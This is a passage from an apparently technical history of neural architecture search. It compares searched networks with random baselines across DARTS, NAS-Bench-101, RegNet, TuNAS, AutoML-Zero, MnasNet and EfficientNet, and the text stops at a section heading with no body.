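Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with shared weights five more times. The six winners ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% error and averaged 2.92%. On the 10,000 test images, the new DARTS cell made 14 fewer errors than the average winner. They did not repeat the whole DARTS procedure as often, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to luck. They also report that ASHA beat the published ENAS result of 2.89%, but they base this on the best of ASHA's ten training runs, which had 2.85% error. ASHA's average error was higher than the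 ENAS result.

### Twelve papers, none exactly reproducible

Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other researchers could repeat published searches. They took 12 papers that introduced new search methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018, and looked for the search code, the code for training the final network, a record of any tuning, and the random seeds. Six papers came with search code and seven with training code. None came with all the seeds, so by this standard none was exactly reproducible, and nobody could confirm that a search had produced the architecture in the paper.

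A result can fail this strict test without being wrong. The new DARTS searches came within 0.2 of the published perplexity and 0.02 points of the published error. Yu and colleagues obtained the published perplexity of 55.7 with seed 1267, which the DARTS team had released for its recurrent search. But when they ran the search with the next ten seeds, the quality of the cells varied widely.

A more serious problem was that most of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from one search. Changing only the random seed had shifted Li and Talwalkar's own result by a full point of perplexity, so a single search is weak evidence that one method beats another. Repeating searches was expensive even with the new methods. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. In a 2019 post for Determined AI, where he also worked, Talwalkar recalled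 that he and Li had judged specialized search methods not ready for widespread adoption.

### Comparing a search with no search at all

Random search still tests hundreds of candidates. Yu and colleagues used a lower bar, random sampling, which keeps a single draw untested. They ran four search methods with ten seeds each, drew one random architecture for each of ten seeds, and trained all of them in the same way. Besides ENAS and DARTS, the methods were NAO, which learns to predict an architecture's accuracy from its description, and BayesNAS, which starts with every connection and prunes. From here on, CIFAR-10 results are accuracies rather than errors:

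| Method | Penn Treebank, validation perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy, mean (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy, best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.76 ± 0.10 | 96.95 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 96.80 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17 | 97.10 |
| BayesNAS | not tested | 95.99 ± 0.25 | 96.41 |
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.48 ± 0.18 | 96.74 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the search methods do about as well as random sampling. On Penn Treebank that is right, or even generous to the search methods, because random cells were better on average than those from DARTS and NAO, and the best single cell in the experiment was a random one. On CIFAR-10, however, ENAS and NAO classified about 28 and 38 more images correctly than random sampling, and the paper's own significance tests indicate that chance would rarely produce gaps that large. DARTS gained 14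 images, which could easily be luck.

The gains may be so small because the search space contains nothing much better than its average, or because the searches miss the better architectures it contains. Yu and colleagues tested this in the two small spaces where they knew every architecture's true performance. In the space of 32 recurrent cells, none of the three methods they tried found the best cell in ten runs. The cells from DARTS were worse than the average of all 32, with a perplexity of 71.29 against 69.69, and never ranked in the top five. ENAS chose the same mediocre cell every time. The best cell had a perplexity of 65.38, so this space did contain a better architecture that the searches missed.

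The second space was NAS-Bench-101, with its 423,624 image cells. Yu and colleagues took the best cell from ten runs of each method and calculated the chance that it would beat ten random cells. If a cell has rank r, a random cell ranks below it with probability 1 − r/423,624, and ten random cells all do so with probability

(1 − r/423,624)¹⁰

The formula printed in their appendix is different, but this one reproduces their figures:

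| Method | Scores used in the search | Best rank in ten runs | Accuracy (%) | Chance of beating ten random cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | shared weights | 96,939 | 92.54 | 7 |
| DARTS | shared weights | 57,079 | 93.02 | 24 |
| NAO | shared weights | 19,552 | 93.33 | 62 |
| ENAS | true accuracies | 4,610 | 94.04 | 90 |
| NAO | true accuracies | 3,543 | 94.11 | 92 |

The best of ten random cells would rank about 38,500th on average, ahead of the cells ENAS and DARTS found with shared weights. NAO did better, but its final choice always came from its initial random pool, so it was in effect a random search.

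With true accuracies, ENAS and NAO found cells in about the top 1% (last two rows), which confirms that the poor rankings from shared weights were the cause.

However, a controller that learns from the table looks up many accuracies, while random choice gets only ten in this comparison. A random search with 69 look-ups would have a 50% chance of finding a cell in the top 1%. The experiment therefore shows that ENAS and NAO can beat random sampling when their scores are accurate, but not that they beat random search.

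### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested whether such small gains were typical. They took eight search methods whose code they could get and five image datasets. For each combination, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight random architectures from that method's own search space. They trained both groups with that method's own recipe and computed the relative improvement:

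RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random

Here A_search and A_random are the average accuracies of the two groups. If random architectures average 97.0% and searched ones 97.3%, RI is 0.31. A well-designed search space or a good training recipe raises both averages, so neither can make the search itself look effective.

| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
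|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, searching gave worse networks than picking at random. Only PDARTS, a version of DARTS that narrows the choice of operations in three stages, beat random selection on all five datasets. Seven of the eight methods beat it on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 of 32 cases on the other datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers had tuned most of the methods on CIFAR-10. Some of the differences are tiny in absolute terms. Sport8 has 1,579 images, with about 316 in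 its test set, so a single test image accounts for 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

The training recipe mattered much more than the search method. Yang and colleagues drew eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The simplest recipe trained for 600 passes through the data. The fullest added cutout, a learned set of image distortions, random removal of paths, an extra classifier partway through the network, 900 more passes and more channels. It beat the simplest by over 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. With the fullest recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record. Adding channels also changes the architecture, so the training changes alone account for somewhat less than the full gap.

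The choice of operations, which is a large part of what a DARTS search determines, made little difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor version of the search space, replacing the more efficient filters with plain ones as large as 11 by 11 pixels. The average accuracy of its random networks was only 0.18 points lower. They concluded that accuracy depends mostly on the hand-designed layout of the cells.

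### What the best of N random draws can gain

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space with the usual DARTS recipe. The architectures' accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. One can estimate from these figures how much a larger random search would gain.

Suppose that the accuracies in the space follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with this average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy of the best of N random networks is then

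μ + c_N · σ

where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of N:

| Networks tested (N) | c_N | Expected best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 97.61 |
| 214 | 2.77 | 97.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 97.78 |
| 20,000 | 4.02 | 97.95 |

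The NASNet and AmoebaNet searches each tested 20,000 candidates. In the DARTS space, a random search of that size would do 93 times as much work as one with 214 candidates and improve on its result by less than 0.3 points. With enough processors, the larger search could test all its candidates at once and take no longer than the smaller one.

Even this estimate is probably too high. The best of the 214 networks reached 97.56%, 11 test images short of the expected 97.67%. This is weak evidence on its own, because a bell curve would produce a maximum this low about one time in ten. But the worst network was 0.85 points below the average, while the best was only 0.53 points above it. A bell curve would produce a minimum that low in only about 2% of samples of this size. The real distribution seems to have a longer tail of poor networks than of good ones.

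Random variation in training reduces the gain further. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures with two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, which means they put 74% of pairs in the same order. If this noise also follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.115 points, and it accounts for a quarter of the variance among the 214 networks. The winner of a random search would therefore lose about a quarter of its lead over the average when retrained with a new seed. By this estimate, testing 20,000 networks instead of 214 would gain about 0.2 points.

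Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, found evidence of the same noise in NAS-Bench-101, which records three training runs for each cell. They fitted a model to one run of each cell and used it to predict the average of the other two. The model was off by 0.34 points on average, while the accuracy recorded in the first run was off by 0.45, so a prediction based on similar cells was more reliable than a single training run.

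The formula also helps explain why the early random baselines looked weak. The expected best of 700 networks is 0.27 points above the expected best of 24. On CIFAR-10, the cell selected with ASHA from over 700 candidates was 0.26 points better than the DARTS team's best of 24. Both teams selected cells using results from incomplete training, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but the larger sample could account for the whole improvement.

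### Whether the strategy or the searching adds little

Critics of architecture search used these results to make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the search strategy adds little, because a program that learns from its scores hardly beats a random search that uses the same amount of computation. The second is that searching at all adds little, because the winner hardly beats an architecture picked at random without testing. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) recommend comparing every new method with both random search and random sampling, which tests the two claims separately.

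Li and Talwalkar's results support the claim about strategies, at least in the DARTS spaces, but they do not show that searching is useless. Testing over 300 random cells instead of eight lowered perplexity from 59.4 to 56.4, a larger improvement than any strategy in their table made over random search. Yang and colleagues' best random network classified 53 more images correctly than their average one, also without any learned strategy. Their comparison of eight methods supports the claim about searching, but partly because the searches were poor. In the same space, DARTS gained about 0.3 points over the average, while training 214 random networks and keeping the best gained 0.5 but took far more computation.

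Defenders of search strategies replied that the critics had tested them on easy problems. Bender and colleagues, at Google, pointed out in 2020 that most of the negative results came from CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, and some from heavily restricted search spaces. They ran their own method, TuNAS, on ImageNet in three spaces of increasing size. TuNAS combines shared weights with a controller trained by REINFORCE, and also has to meet a limit on how long the network takes to classify an image. For the random baseline, they used only networks within a millisecond of the same limit. The figures are validation accuracies in percent:

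| Architectures in the space | One random network | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Existing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

One TuNAS search takes about as much computing as training 15 to 30 random networks, so the fair comparison is with the best of 20. TuNAS beat that network by 0.9, 2.0 and 2.5 points in the three search spaces. These differences are large for ImageNet and much larger than the variation between repeated searches, which Bender and colleagues ran five times in each space. Li and Talwalkar had suggested judging a search method by how many times more computing random search would need to match it. By that measure, random search would need more than 8 times as much computing as TuNAS, because even the best of 250 random networks did worse.

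In the same table, the best of 250 random networks provides about two thirds of the total improvement from an average random network to the TuNAS result. With the standard deviations that Bender and colleagues report, the bell-curve formula predicts 76.4%, 76.3% and 76.5% for the best of 250, almost exactly what TuNAS reached. The actual results were 0.8 to 1.6 points lower. Random search ran out of good candidates sooner than the formula predicts, as it had in the DARTS space.

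However, TuNAS barely improved on the existing designs, made by people and earlier searches, that Bender and colleagues had built the search spaces around. They also confirmed one of the critics' main points when they retrained older networks with their own recipe. The searched network MnasNet had a published lead of 2.5 points over the hand-designed MobileNetV2, but the lead was 1.2 points when both used the same recipe, so better training had accounted for about half of it.

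A strategy can also help in the DARTS space. Zela and colleagues collected about 60,000 trained networks from it, roughly half of them drawn at random, and used them to fit models that predict the accuracy of any other network in the space. These models let researchers simulate thousands of GPU-hours of searching in seconds, so they can repeat a search with many seeds. In such a simulation, the method in *Generative Adversarial Neural Architecture Search* (2021) beat random search at every budget tried, and beat evolution once both had tested 3,000 candidates. But where 214 random networks span only 1.4 points, no strategy can outperform the others by much.

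Lindauer and Hutter acknowledged that the critical papers had led to "serious scepticism of outsiders". In response, they recommended 14 practices, including releasing the code, repeating every search with several seeds, and counting the time spent choosing among several searches in the total search time. They also traced part of the problem to the benchmarks. After more than 300 papers, the field still relied mainly on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, and on many existing benchmarks random search often came within 0.5% of the best possible result. They called for search spaces in which the best architectures are much better than anything random search finds.

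## Who designs the space being searched (2019 to 2021)

Random search may have done well in the DARTS space because people had already built most of the useful knowledge into it, which left even a perfect search strategy little to gain. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the space. If it is right, random search should keep working where people choose the options well and fail where they leave more choices open.

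### Networks wired at random

In NASNet's search space, people had fixed the rules for how the blocks of a cell could connect, and the controller could not change them. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues at Facebook AI Research argued in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019) that these rules contain a great deal of human knowledge, which helps explain why random search had matched more sophisticated strategies. They replaced the rules with random graphs.

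"Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition" (2019) used three standard models from graph theory. The Erdős–Rényi model joins each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. The Barabási–Albert model adds nodes one at a time and tends to join each new node to those that already have many connections. The Watts–Strogatz model places the nodes in a ring, joins each to its K nearest neighbors, and then moves one end of each connection to a random node with probability P. The best setting had 32 nodes, K = 4 and P = 0.75, which gives 64 connections and moves about 48 of them.

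To turn a graph into part of a network, the program numbers the nodes and points every connection from the lower number to the higher, so that no signal can loop. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with learned positive weights, applies a 3-by-3 separable convolution, and sends copies of the result along every outgoing connection. One extra node feeds the graph and another averages its outputs. A small network consists mainly of three such graphs in a row. Because an additional connection adds almost no computation, networks with different wiring need nearly the same amount, typically within 2%.

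Xie and colleagues sampled five networks for each setting and reported their average accuracy rather than the best result. All of the networks trained successfully on ImageNet. Accuracy varied little among networks from the same setting, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the averages for different settings ranged from 70.7% to 73.8%. The choice of random process therefore mattered much more than which networks it happened to produce. The ranking of the settings stayed nearly the same when the team replaced the separable convolutions with ordinary ones or with pooling.

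They then trained the best setting for longer and compared it with existing networks:

| Network | Wiring | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | hand | 0.59 | 74.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | hand | 0.59 | 74.9 |
| NASNet-A, small | search | 0.56 | 74.0 |
| AmoebaNet-C | search | 0.57 | 75.7 |
| Random, average of five | chance | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-50 | hand | 4.1 | 77.1 |
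| ResNeXt-50 | hand | 4.2 | 78.4 |
| Random, average of five | chance | 4.0 | 79.0 |

ResNeXt is a hand-designed variant of ResNet that splits the channels of some layers into groups and filters each group separately. The random networks' 1.9-point lead over the 50-layer ResNet overstates the benefit of the wiring, because the random networks also had about 25% more weights and extra regularization, with connections dropped during training and dropout before the final layer. Among the largest networks, the searched ones were still about 1 point ahead of the random ones, but they used around 50% more computation and trained for longer.

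People still made most of the design decisions. Xie and colleagues fixed the number of stages, the number of nodes, the single operation and where the image shrinks, and they chose K and P by trial and error. In their view, architecture search had moved the human work to "network generator engineering" rather than automating design. Other researchers have continued to use the method, and *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025), for instance, applies it to chest X-rays.

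### Comparing whole spaces instead of winners

If the space matters this much, researchers need a way to tell a good space from a bad one. They usually compared the best network from each. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) showed that this method can mislead when more networks are sampled from one space than from the other. They drew groups of 100 and 1,000 random networks from the same space of ResNets and compared the best of each group. The larger group won in 90% of trials. A laboratory with more processors can therefore appear to have designed a better space only because it tested more networks.

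They proposed comparing the whole distribution of errors instead. For n random networks with errors e₁ to eₙ, they plotted

F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / n

for every value of e. One space is better than another if its curve is higher, meaning that more of its networks do better than any given standard. Larger networks also tend to be more accurate, so the team weighted the samples to give every range of sizes the same influence.

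To check the method, they trained 100,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 25,000 from each of four hand-designed spaces. Samples of 100 to 1,000 networks gave nearly the same curve as the full set. Training 500 of these small networks took about 250 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for one 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. All 500 can train at the same time.

The curves also show how much a single human idea can improve a search space. Two of the spaces were identical except that one had skip connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced with ResNet in 2015. Over 80% of random networks exceeded 92% accuracy with skip connections, compared with about 15% without them. Skip connections improved nearly every network in the space, which makes any later search easier.

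Radosavovic and colleagues then drew about 1,000 networks from each of five spaces that architecture searches had used. The oldest two, from NASNet and AmoebaNet, were clearly the worst, and the DARTS space was the best. So some of the progress that researchers had credited to new search strategies may have come from better spaces. The spaces had improved partly because designers learned from earlier searches. The designers of one later space, for example, had removed five operations that the NASNet search never selected.

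A space of ordinary ResNeXt networks, with no searched cells, was about as good as the DARTS space for networks with equal numbers of weights, and slightly worse at equal computation. When the team trained the best network from this space with the DARTS recipe, it reached 97.25% accuracy, compared with 97.37% for the DARTS network, a difference of 12 test images. The same recipe raised the accuracy of the 110-layer ResNet of 2015 from its published 93.39% to 96.35%.

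### RegNet: narrowing a space step by step

The next year, the group used these comparisons to design a space. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) started with networks of four stages, each a stack of identical ResNeXt blocks. Each stage had four settings: the number of blocks (depth), the number of channels (width), how much each block reduces the number of channels in its middle (bottleneck ratio), and the size of the channel groups. These 16 settings allow about 10¹⁸ architectures.

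The team trained 500 random networks from this space on ImageNet, each for only 10 passes through the data. They looked for patterns among the good networks, turned a pattern into a restriction, and sampled the restricted space to see whether the distribution had improved:

| Restriction added | Free settings | Architectures | Effect on random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | |
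| Same bottleneck ratio in all stages | 13 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | almost none |
| Same group size in all stages | 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | almost none |
| Width never decreases | 10 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | much better |
| Depth never decreases | 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | better |
| Widths follow a line | 6 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | better on average than the original space |

The steps with almost no effect were useful too, because they removed choices that people had thought they needed to make.

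The last restriction came from plotting the widths of the 20 best networks, block by block. Individual networks varied a lot, but together they followed a straight line, with block j having a width of about 48(j + 1). Since all the blocks in a stage must have the same width, the team turned the line into steps:

uⱼ = w₀ + wₐ · j

sⱼ = log(uⱼ / w₀) / log(wₘ), rounded to the nearest whole number

wⱼ = w₀ · wₘ^sⱼ

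Here w₀ is the starting width, wₐ is the slope of the line, and wₘ is the factor by which the width grows from one stage to the next. Suppose w₀ and wₐ are both 48, wₘ is 2.5, and the network has 20 blocks, numbered from 0. The third block has u₂ = 144, so s₂ = log 3 / log 2.5 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, and its width is 48 × 2.5 = 120. Working through all 20 blocks gives stages of 1, 2, 6 and 11 blocks, with widths of 48, 120, 300 and 750, so w₀, wₐ, wₘ and the number of blocks determine all eight of these settings.

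Radosavovic and colleagues called the final space RegNet, for its regular networks. Good networks are so common in it that a random sample of about 32 is likely to include one. They had developed the space with small networks and very short training, but its advantage also held for larger networks, longer training, five stages and other kinds of block. They also found that the best networks had about 20 blocks whatever the computing budget, and that narrowing the signal inside a block didn't help. Both findings went against common practice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning (2021)* presents the rules as general design principles.

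This use of parallel experiments differs from Zoph and Le's. Training 100 of the small networks took about as much arithmetic as fully training one 50-layer ResNet, so training 500 networks for each of the six spaces would take about as much as 30 such runs. The researchers could train all the networks in one space at once, but they had to work through the six spaces in order, because they chose each restriction after studying the results of the last. Their insight was also less deep than ResNet's, because they established which widths work well but not why a straight line should be good.

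The resulting networks were modestly better than existing ones. For each computing budget, the team sampled 25 RegNets and retrained the best. One with 3.2 billion multiply-adds reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the 50-layer ResNet and 78.1% for the 50-layer ResNeXt, both of which needed nearly 30% more computation.

"Designing Network Design Spaces" also compared RegNets with EfficientNets, a family designed with architecture search and a rule for scaling networks up. Under the same simple training recipe, the smallest EfficientNet was 1 point more accurate than its RegNet counterpart, while a large RegNet was 1.4 points more accurate than the largest EfficientNet tested and ran more than four times as fast. That EfficientNet reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with its published 83.3%, and scored slightly below the next smaller one, so the simple recipe probably put large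 EfficientNets at a disadvantage.

### NAS-Bench-101: a space where random search falls short

RegNet's designers removed poor networks from a space until almost any choice was good, whereas NAS-Bench-101, the table of trained cells that Yu and colleagues had used, keeps the poor ones. It contains every distinct cell within its size limits, including some with only pooling. Each cell has up to five operations, and each operation is a 1-by-1 convolution, a 3-by-3 convolution or a pooling step. Ying and colleagues published the table in 2019. They trained every cell three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of about 5 million runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 TPU-years. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) still includes the table among its benchmarks.

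Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, simulated each method 600 times by looking up the cells' scores. The search picks a cell by its validation accuracy, and the figures below are accuracies on the test images, which are about a point lower:

| Method | Cells trained | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66 |
| Aging evolution | 2,000 | 93.97 |
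| Aging evolution | 5,000 | 94.04 |
| Training every cell and picking the best validation score | 423,624 | 94.18 |

Even training every cell does not reliably identify the one with the highest test accuracy, 94.32%, because validation scores are noisy, so 94.18% is a fairer target. Random search fell short of that target by 52 test images. The cell it picked would rank, on average, about 212th of all 423,624 by validation score, in the top 0.05%, so the very best cells are rare. With the same number of cells, evolution closed about 60% of the gap between random search and the target.

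Learning from scores clearly helped here, but it didn't take many rounds. Wen and colleagues trained 172 random cells and fitted a small neural network to predict a cell's accuracy from its layout. They used it to rank untrained cells, trained the most promising, and kept the best. The method needed roughly 220 trained cells to match the test accuracy that evolution reached with 5,000, making it about 23 times faster. With enough processors to train each batch in parallel, it takes only two rounds of training.

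People contributed to that result. After looking at the 172 scores, Wen and colleagues saw that many cells were very bad, and added a first stage to the predictor that discards any cell unlikely to exceed 91% accuracy. This cut the predictor's average squared error by about two thirds. Still, two large rounds with a good model of the results beat many small evolutionary steps, so the number of rounds needed depends partly on the search method.

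### What TuNAS gained from a wider space

Bender and colleagues, whose method TuNAS had beaten random search on ImageNet, also tested letting a search make a decision that people had made for it. In their smallest space, they fixed the number of filters in each layer at nearly the values in MnasNet, which an earlier search had found by training thousands of candidates. When they replaced these values with simple rules that double the filters at regular points, and let TuNAS choose everything else, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to between 73.5% and 74.0%.

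They then let the search choose the number of filters itself, from seven options per layer. The figures are ImageNet test accuracies in percent:

| Search | Filters fixed | Filters searched |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 random networks | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| TuNAS without warm-up | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| TuNAS with warm-up | 75.0 | 75.3 |

The wider space made random search worse and the full version of TuNAS slightly better, so the gap between them grew from 1.0 to 2.1 points.

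The middle row shows that widening the space did not by itself improve TuNAS's results. All candidates share one set of filters in each layer, and a candidate with 96 filters uses the first 96. The first filters therefore train all the time, and the last ones train only when the controller chooses a wide layer, which makes wide layers look worse than they are. Bender and colleagues fixed this with a warm-up. During the first quarter of the search, the program often switches on all the filters and operations, but does so less and less as the search goes on. With the warm-up, the wider space beat the fixed filters by 0.3 points.

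### AutoML-Zero: searching without layers

Real had compared his 2017 search to building a house from high-quality bricks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) instead searched for complete learning algorithms made from 65 elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, multiplying a vector by a matrix, or taking a sine. The list contained no layers, gradients or anything else specific to machine learning.

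A candidate is a short computer program with three functions. Setup runs once, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the right answer. Here is how linear regression trained by gradient descent could look, where v0 is the input, s0 the right answer, s1 the prediction and v1 the weights:

```
Setup:
    s3 = 0.01          (learning rate)
Predict:
    s1 = dot(v0, v1)
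Learn:
    s2 = s0 - s1       (error)
    s2 = s3 * s2
    v2 = s2 * v0
    v1 = v1 + v2       (new weights)
```

An algorithm generally stops working if any line of its Learn function is missing or uses the wrong variable, so good programs are extremely rare. Real and colleagues tested this with random search, and made the task easier by allowing only the necessary operations and giving each function the same length as in a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-designed linear regressor. Aging evolution found such programs five times as often. Its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and random search found no solution on data that a linear model can't fit.

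On that data, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients layer by layer. The team had a small neural network with random weights label the examples. When the search used a single dataset, the evolved program stored the network's weights as constants. When it used up to 100 datasets, each requiring different weights, this shortcut no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned its weights by gradient descent. The researchers had again restricted the operations to those the solution needed.

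The main experiments had none of these restrictions, and every program started out empty. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days, or 50,000 core-days. Testing was fast because the tasks were tiny, such as telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart after compressing each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, one run would cover more than 10¹² programs, compared with the 20,000 candidates tested in the NASNet search.

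In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then retuned the best program's constants and tested it on full-size images. They gave the hand-designed methods as much computation for tuning as the search had used. The program chose the right one of two classes 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model.

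The best program used several techniques that researchers already knew. It added noise to the input, multiplied two noisy versions of it together through a matrix of weights, and scaled every gradient to the same length. For predictions it used the sum of the weights from all training steps, which has the same effect here as averaging them. Other runs started from a working two-layer network and adapted it to the task. All 30 runs limited to short training developed the standard method of shrinking the learning rate over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs with longer training.

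The result was still far from the state of the art. The program had a 16% error rate with two classes, while AmoebaNet-B had an error rate of about 2% with ten. The search space could not express convolution or batch normalization, and evolution would have had to invent each layer of a deep network separately. The researchers also had to work out what the winning programs did. They removed redundant lines, looked for code that had appeared in several independent runs, and tested whether it helped by taking it out or adding it to simpler programs.

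Widening a space requires more computation and also makes the search more sequential. In the DARTS space, a program could draw all its candidates at once and lose little accuracy. In the AutoML-Zero space, Real and colleagues attribute evolution's success to intermediate discoveries that later ones build on, which random search cannot use. But a wider space also lets a search improve on choices that people had fixed, as TuNAS did with the number of filters. So far that had gained a few tenths of a point, and the widest space had yielded mostly techniques that people already had. People still set the boundaries of all these spaces, and researchers only later began to give that job to language models.

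## Searched and hand-designed models in use (2017 to 2026)

Engineers who put a network into a product care about speed as well as accuracy, and they can combine searched parts with hand-designed ones. Most of the searched image networks that became popular included both.

### MnasNet and MobileNetV3: searching for speed on a phone

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a search at Google for networks that run well on phones. Its designers timed every candidate on a real Pixel phone, because the number of multiply-adds is a poor guide to speed. The hand-designed MobileNet and the small NASNet-A need about the same number, 575 and 564 million, but MobileNet took 113 milliseconds per image and NASNet-A took 183. A controller like NASNet's received this reward:

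reward = accuracy × (latency / T)^w

Latency is the time per image, T is the target of 75 milliseconds, and w sets the trade-off between accuracy and speed. The team had observed that doubling the latency usually raises a network's accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Two networks that differ only in this way should receive the same reward, so 1.05 × 2^w = 1, which gives w = −0.07.

The search space was based on the hand-designed MobileNetV2. For each block of the network, the program chose a layer type, the number of layers (the same as in MobileNetV2, one more or one fewer) and the number of filters (0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as many as in MobileNetV2). It tested about 8,000 candidates, training each for five passes through ImageNet. This took 4.5 days on 64 TPU devices, or 288 device-days. The team then fully trained the best 15.

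MnasNet reached 75.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with a latency of 78 milliseconds, compared with 72.0% at 75 milliseconds for MobileNetV2. Part of this lead came from squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed component that averages each channel over the image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. Without this component, the search found a model that reached 74.5%. Retraining by Bender and colleagues showed that a better training recipe accounted for about half of the remaining lead, so the searched layout contributed a little over 1 of the 3.2 points.

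People and programs took turns designing the next version, MobileNetV3. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) starts its larger model from MnasNet, because the same controller and search space kept giving similar results. A program called NetAdapt then trimmed the network in steps. At each step, it generated many slightly faster versions, trained each one briefly from the current weights, and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and time saved. The versions within a step can train in parallel, but each step starts from the version kept in the previous one.

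The researchers then found slow layers outside the search space. Near its end, the network expanded the signal to many channels at each of 49 positions, then averaged over the positions. The researchers moved the averaging first so that the expansion happens only once, which also let them drop several other layers. This saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. They also cut the first layer from 32 filters to 16, because many were mirror images of each other, and saved another 2 milliseconds. MobileNetV3 matched MnasNet's accuracy of 75.2% and ran in 51 milliseconds on a phone, compared with 71 for MnasNet. The two manual changes account for almost half of the difference.

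### EfficientNet: a searched network and a scaling rule

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched only for a small network and used a hand-made rule to enlarge it. They searched MnasNet's space again, but rewarded low numbers of multiply-adds instead of low latency, since they had no particular device in mind. The rule enlarges the resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, in three ways at once:

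depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, image size × γ^φ, where α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

Computation grows in proportion to the depth, and with the square of the width and of the image size. Raising φ by 1 therefore roughly doubles it. A small grid search gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. At φ = 1, the network has 20% more layers and 10% more channels, and its images grow from 224 to about 258 pixels across, for 1.92 times the computation. Tan and Le compared the rule with the usual practice of enlarging one dimension:

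| EfficientNet-B0 enlarged by | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 77.3 |
| Depth | 1.8 | 79.0 |
| Width | 1.8 | 78.9 |
| Image size | 1.9 | 79.1 |
| All three | 1.8 | 81.1 |

Tan and Le's scaling rule also improved the hand-designed ResNet-50, which reached 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 16.7 billion multiply-adds, compared with 78.1% when they only made it deeper. EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% with 0.7 billion, so the starting network seemed to matter a lot too. The largest version, EfficientNet-B7, had 66 million weights and equalled the record of 84.3%, set by an AmoebaNet enlarged to 557 million weights. Tan and Le credited the architecture, the scaling and the training settings together.

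### Old ResNets with a new recipe

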